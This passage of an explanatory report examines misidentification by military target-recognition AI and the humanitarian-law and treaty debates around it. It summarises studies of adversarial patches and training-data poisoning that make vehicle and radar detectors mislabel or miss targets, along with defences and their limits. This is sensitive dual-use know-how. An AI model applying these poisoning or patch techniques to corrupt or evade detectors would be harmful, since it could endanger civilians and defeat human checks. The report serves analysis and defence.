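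Lemeire and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, even if the network only mistook one type of tank for another and a weapon might still have struck it. The simulation also left out radar shadows and echoes between the reflectors and the vehicle, and nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on radar recognition. The weakness is still plausible. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) found, much as Shaya did, that a radar classifier relied more on the background than on the target, which would let an opponent influence the result by changing the surroundings.

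*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a 92.59 percent success rate for cold patches against infrared pedestrian detectors in physical experiments. *AdvDyn* (2026) reports that fixed infrared patterns drift in temperature and that their sharp edges blur outdoors. Both can be right, since the cold patches use smooth shapes that have less fine detail to lose to blurring.

### A test with civilian cars

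Liezenga and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, came closest to measuring the danger to civilians. They collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, added a small patch to some of the training images, and relabelled those images "military truck". They trained detectors on this poisoned data, then put the patch on every test image and counted how often the detectors mislabelled a vehicle as a military truck.

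The ranges below are for YOLOv10, the newer of the two detectors, across nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines missed objects and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

| Training images poisoned | Success rate of the attack (%) | F1 score on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 94.9 |
| 20% | 5–10 | 88–92 |
| 30% | 17–39 | 80–86 |
| 40% | 37–50 | 65–77 |

An attacker who could corrupt two-fifths of the training data would succeed up to half the time, but the detector would become so poor that its developers would probably notice. The patch may not have been the main cause of the errors, because the poisoned detectors often mislabelled clean images as military trucks about as frequently as patched ones. This suggests that the false labels had made them prone to this error with or without the patch. Such a detector would endanger civilian cars that carried no patch, although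 ordinary testing should reveal the fault.

The test was entirely digital. It shows that poisoning can create dangerous false positives, but its success rates combine cars with tanks, so they don't show how many civilian cars the detectors labelled as military.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Distance is probably the attacker's biggest problem. In the images that Shrestha and colleagues used, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal spans about 36 pixels. From ten times as far away, the same camera would record the decal in fewer than four pixels, too few to show its pattern. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, flew drones over cars carrying 1.2-metre printed boards and found that the boards worked at 10 to 100 metres. Since Ukrainian systems can recognise targets from about a kilometre away, a patch might fail at that range but still disrupt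 the final approach.

Viewing angle and weather also limit these attacks. Long and colleagues' boards stopped working reliably when the car was turned more than 50 or 60 degrees relative to the camera. When Woo and Lee tried designing patches to withstand simulated fog, rain and snow, the patches generally became less effective at lowering the detector's confidence, even in the simulated weather. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) found in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* that the more practical a change to a vehicle was, the less it tended to deceive the detector.

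An attacker without access to the target network can design a patch using a substitute and hope that it also works on the real one. On one set of digital drone images, Long and colleagues' patches hid 58 to 70 percent of vehicles from the detector they were designed for and 45 to 57 percent from other detectors. The drop is modest, but all the detectors were trained on the same images, and a military network trained on secret data could differ much more. An opponent might still obtain that network by capturing a drone that carries it.

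The evidence supports taking patches seriously at short range when the attacker knows the software. It is weak for long range and unfamiliar software.

### How well do defences work?

Developers can train a network on altered images so that it learns to ignore the alterations, but this often makes it worse at its normal task. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy losses of up to 20 percent on ordinary images for classifiers, and a 36 percent loss in average precision for one object detection defence. Puscas adds that a network trained to resist one attack may remain vulnerable to others.

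Wang and colleagues' own method avoids much of this drawback. During training, they black out the background and put random patches on the vehicles. The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on ordinary images, and under attack it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. Printed patches gave similar results. But the tests involved finding hidden cars, mostly with a fixed traffic camera. Wang and colleagues warn that training only on blacked-out images would cause many false positives, so they mix the original images back in at the end of training. A defence against hiding could therefore put civilians in more danger if its developers measured only missed targets.

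Developers can also scan training data for poisoned images. Given one patched and one clean image from the military vehicle set, Liezenga and colleagues' scanner rates the patched one more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. Half of their test images carried a patch, but real poisoning might be much rarer. If one image in 1,000 were poisoned, a scanner that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean images would raise about 50 false alarms for each poisoned image.

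Combining sensors helps only if the same trick does not fool all of them. Long and colleagues showed that one printed board could disrupt both visible and infrared detection of cars, because its colours warm differently in sunlight. In one comparison, it succeeded 71.5 percent of the time in visible light and 75.6 percent in infrared, while plain coloured boards never exceeded 11 percent. Radar, which does not depend on colour or heat, might still have detected the cars, but the test did not include it.

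### Would a person catch the deception?

Amoroso and colleagues argue that a human operator can serve as a fail-safe. Adversarial examples exploit differences between how networks and people process images, so a person would not mistake the altered school bus for an ostrich. If a weapon needs the operator's approval, the operator should catch the error before it attacks.

The argument for human checking is strongest for false positives. Someone who reviews the software's alerts can reject a bus labelled as a truck, but will not see a tank that the software failed to flag. Human checking is therefore better at protecting civilians than at finding hidden targets.

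Catching the error also depends on the operator having a clear image and time to look at it. A drone operator is more likely to see a bus labeled as a military truck than one labeled as an ostrich, and in a distant infrared image both vehicles may be warm rectangles. Radar images are even harder to read, and Lemeire and colleagues note that people who struggle with them are likely to rely on algorithms. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw only a symbol on a display, so it could not spot the mistake by eye. A good decoy or a false military marking can fool the operator as well as the network.

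Puscas describes two hypothetical attacks with opposite outcomes. In one, an attacker tampers with the labels in the training data, the software identifies civilian buses as military vehicles with high confidence, and hurried operators approve a strike. In the other, an attacker paints military insignia on buses, but the operators realise what has happened and switch the software off. Puscas does not explain how they notice, so the scenarios illustrate the disagreement but do not settle it.

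Amoroso and colleagues accept that opponents can also manipulate decision support systems, including the explanations some of them give. In one experiment they cite, a network correctly identified a truck in a slightly altered picture, but its explanation highlighted only the cloudy sky. They give no data on how often people catch such errors. Their case for keeping a person in the decision is reasonable, but that person needs the original image, enough time and preferably a source of information that the attacker has not tampered with.

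## What do the law, the ICRC and states require?

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places duties on the person who approves a strike using recognition software, the commander who relies on the software and the state that bought it, not on the software itself. IHL sets no minimum accuracy for target recognition, so whether a misidentification breaks the law depends largely on what the people involved knew and how carefully they checked.

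### The rules that a misidentification can break

SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which draws on a February 2025 workshop in Stockholm, sets out the main rules. They appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and are also customary law, which binds every party to a conflict.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, combatants and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Software that labels a civilian lorry as a missile launcher can lead its users to break this rule. The principle of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Users may break this rule if the software misses civilians near a real target, such as a family sheltering beside a launcher.

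Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires them to treat the person as one. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

The Protocol does not specify how much doubt rules out an attack. In the invented road example in the first section, most alerts at the lowest threshold were false, so a commander could hardly justify firing on an alert alone. At the strictest threshold, one alert in nine was still a lorry, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about that case. The US Air Force test showed that a high confidence score does not remove the doubt.

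Article 36 requires states to review new weapons before using them and determine whether their use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The review depends heavily on the test data. Shaya's radar networks did far worse on new terrain, so a reviewer who saw results only from familiar terrain might approve a weapon for places where it would usually be wrong.

These rules give friendly forces little protection. The principle of distinction protects civilians and people who are out of the fight, so a crew that mistakenly shoots down an allied jet, as Patriot crews did in 2003, generally does not violate it.

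### Why a correct label is not enough

An enemy soldier is a lawful target until he surrenders or a wound puts him out of action. His uniform looks the same afterwards, so a classifier can correctly label him "soldier" when attacking him is illegal.

Participants at SIPRI's workshop discussed a hypothetical loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, which would not attack if it detected arms raised above a head. Several objected that people surrender in different ways in different cultures. Surrender is also rare, so training data contain few examples of it. The participants broadly agreed that a weapon unable to recognise local forms of surrender could not lawfully be used to attack people.

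Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities and regain it when they stop. Software may detect a rifle correctly, but the person holding it could be a fighter, a hunter or a wedding guest firing into the air. SIPRI warns that a system could label all three as fighters if its training data associated groups of armed young men with the enemy.

The same problem arises with objects. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a bus becomes one only through its use, for example while it carries troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, describes such a case in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which a bus carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A classifier that correctly recognised the bus would be unable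 to detect that its use had changed.

### When is an honest mistake a violation?

Compliance depends on what a commander could reasonably have known at the time. A commander who checked a target properly and was still misled by an unforeseeable fault may have obeyed the law, even if civilians died. But a failure to take precautions can be a violation without any intent to harm civilians. SIPRI notes that negligence may be enough, and that people who act on a flawed recommendation without trying to verify it breach the duty of precaution. (A war crime by an individual is a separate question and generally requires more than carelessness.)

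A known error rate makes the defence of honest mistake harder to use. Suppose testers find that the software labels one civilian lorry in 100 as a launcher. At roughly that rate, the middle threshold on the invented road, about two alerts in five were false. A commander who knew both the error rate and the traffic could not claim to be surprised by a false alert. If there was time to fly a drone closer or ask an analyst to look, skipping that check would be hard to excuse.

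Knowing a system's error rate does not make every later mistake illegal, since all weapons sometimes miss and human observers also misidentify targets. Whether the errors follow a pattern matters more. If the software regularly confuses one local make of fuel lorry with a launcher, its users can predict that mistake and guard against it.

A target profile is the set of features that marks something as a target, and experts disagree about how specific it has to be. Some think IHL requires armed forces to assess each target individually, while others think it gives them broad discretion. SIPRI concludes that this discretion does not cover unreasonable criteria that cause "foreseeable and systematic errors". It also argues that the duty of precaution includes choosing representative training data. If so, an armed force could breach that duty even if it had chosen not to measure its software's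 errors.

### Bias and the people software misses

Some of these patterns follow gender, ethnicity, age or disability. SIPRI defines bias in military AI as a systemic, unfair and unintended inclination for or against certain people. It says this bias can cause harm through misidentification, as with the hunters, or through failure to detect protected people or objects. A system trained without images of wheelchair users might not register them as people, and one that estimates civilian presence from phone activity could miss a poor village with few phones. The commander would then underestimate the harm an attack would cause.

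Such errors can become more common during a war. SIPRI cites figures suggesting that people with disabilities make up about 16 percent of a population in peacetime but up to 30 percent during conflict, so data collected before the war would represent them even less well. Better data can only reduce bias, so SIPRI also recommends limits on how armed forces use these systems and checks for bias when they verify targets.

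Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay raised the same concern in a 2024 working paper, warning that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities". They submitted the paper to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons, a forum for states that have joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular types of weapon.

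SIPRI's cases are mostly hypothetical, and it gives no error rates by ethnicity or disability for any fielded weapon. Its account of how bias could arise is convincing because such bias is a form of the distribution shift that researchers have measured in vehicle recognition. The number of people harmed by such errors is unknown.

### The ICRC's case for new limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. One kind is weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. A strict reading of this ban might exclude every learned classifier because, as Holland Michel argued for UNIDIR, some of their failures are certain but impossible to list in advance. The ICRC does not seem to go that far, since it supports draft wording that would require a weapon's identification of targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable".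 This wording leaves open how much reliability is adequate.

The ICRC would also ban weapons aimed at people, including any "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It adds that police forces might adopt them and armed groups or criminals might acquire them. The risk to surrendering soldiers is an especially strong argument because it applies even on a front line with no civilians nearby.

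The remaining weapons could attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would address the case of the bus, because buses would never be permitted targets. It would do less to prevent recognition errors. A weapon restricted to missile launchers could still hit a fuel lorry that it misidentified as a launcher. Missiles are also military objectives by nature, and the Patriot software misidentified the Tornado as one.

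Other controls could reduce that risk. A joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC (2020) identified three types: controls on the weapon's design, the environment where it operates, and how its user interacts with it. Its co-author Vincent Boulanin said the main concern was that the user "does not know or choose the specific target".

Design controls can limit the weapon's targets and tasks, for instance by letting it attack only radars and only for an hour. Controls on the environment can keep it away from civilians, which also raises the base rate of real targets, so a larger share of the same software's alerts will be correct. Human supervision lets someone call off a mistaken attack if they have time and a source of information other than the weapon's own label.

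### The case for relying on existing law

Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is sufficient. IHL already forbids attacks on civilians, requires verification and applies to every weapon, including future ones. At a September 2026 meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for extra restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

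The United States argued in a 2018 working paper to the GGE that automating target identification could let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. It also argued that other uses of autonomy could make commanders more aware of nearby civilians and reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence.

Past human errors support this argument. The crew that shot down the Tornado fired because they thought a missile was about to hit them, whereas an uncrewed battery could wait and risk only equipment. Engineers can measure a classifier's errors and correct them in every copy, which they cannot do with frightened soldiers. A ban could also lead to civilian deaths if commanders replaced a precise autonomous weapon with artillery. Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could not attack a bus full of troops even if it were the safest weapon available.

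Supporters of new rules generally agree that IHL applies but doubt that its general principles give enough guidance. The disagreement among SIPRI's experts over target profiles gives some support to that doubt. Austria told the same September meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC believes that some of the risks require rules beyond existing IHL.

The claim that better recognition spares civilians is plausible but unproven. Testing it would require comparing software's errors with people's in the same conditions, and no such comparison is public. Airwars could not isolate Project Maven's effect in its study of Somalia. The claim is most credible for tanks and ships in open terrain, where ATR works best, and least credible for people, whose legal status can depend on their intentions. A state could therefore accept the American argument for autonomous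 weapons that target tanks and still support the ICRC's proposed ban on those that target people.

### What states wrote down

In 2023 the CCW's member states asked the GGE to formulate, by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as talks continued. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains several provisionally agreed points that bear on misidentification. The table compares it with what is known of later versions.

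| Subject | December 2025 text | In 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target types | Limit "the types of targets" and restrict use to "military objects" | July draft had no restriction to military objectives by nature |
| Testing | Test weapons, including with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments" | July draft also called for adequate predictability and reliability |
| Bias | "Prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias", and automation bias too | Safeguards on bias remained in the 3 September draft |
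| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Final report requires control and human judgement |

The ICRC cites the "military objects" clause as an earlier version of the restriction it wants. The clause is looser, however, because a bus carrying troops could also count as a military object. The provisions on testing and bias used "should" instead of "must", and none set a maximum error rate.

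The group began its final week of talks on 31 August 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, records the chair's announcement that he had removed a paragraph whose mandatory wording some delegations rejected. Austria said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. Under a similar provision in the December text, states were to refrain from making or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL. The changes the chair listed did not include either of the ICRC's proposed additions, the ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objectives by nature.

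The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without an operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a system's capability matters, not its intended purpose. A weapon set to find and attack any tank would count, because it selects which tanks to hit. A weapon used against a particular formation that staff had identified is a different case.

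This leaves out much of the software involved in recorded incidents. A decision support system such as Maven proposes targets to a person, and a Ukrainian drone that follows a target its operator chose has not selected that target. The boundary may be hard to draw, though. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the wording could cover separate sensors and analysis software that are merely able to feed information to an autonomous weapon, and that states might then have to review these too under Article 36.

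States also disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant human control. It said that "must" referred only to duties each state already had. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also criticised the report but called it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states supported using the group's work for this purpose, up from 42 a year earlier.

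### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block any proposal.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal weakened overnight. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and by 2:00 on Saturday morning the draft no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both phrases were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

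The work is due to take two years. Conference president Julien Thoni said it should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which it allows subject to regulation, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The work could still produce specific rules on target types or testing, but the decision does not require any, and Russia or the United States could veto a binding text at the end. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.
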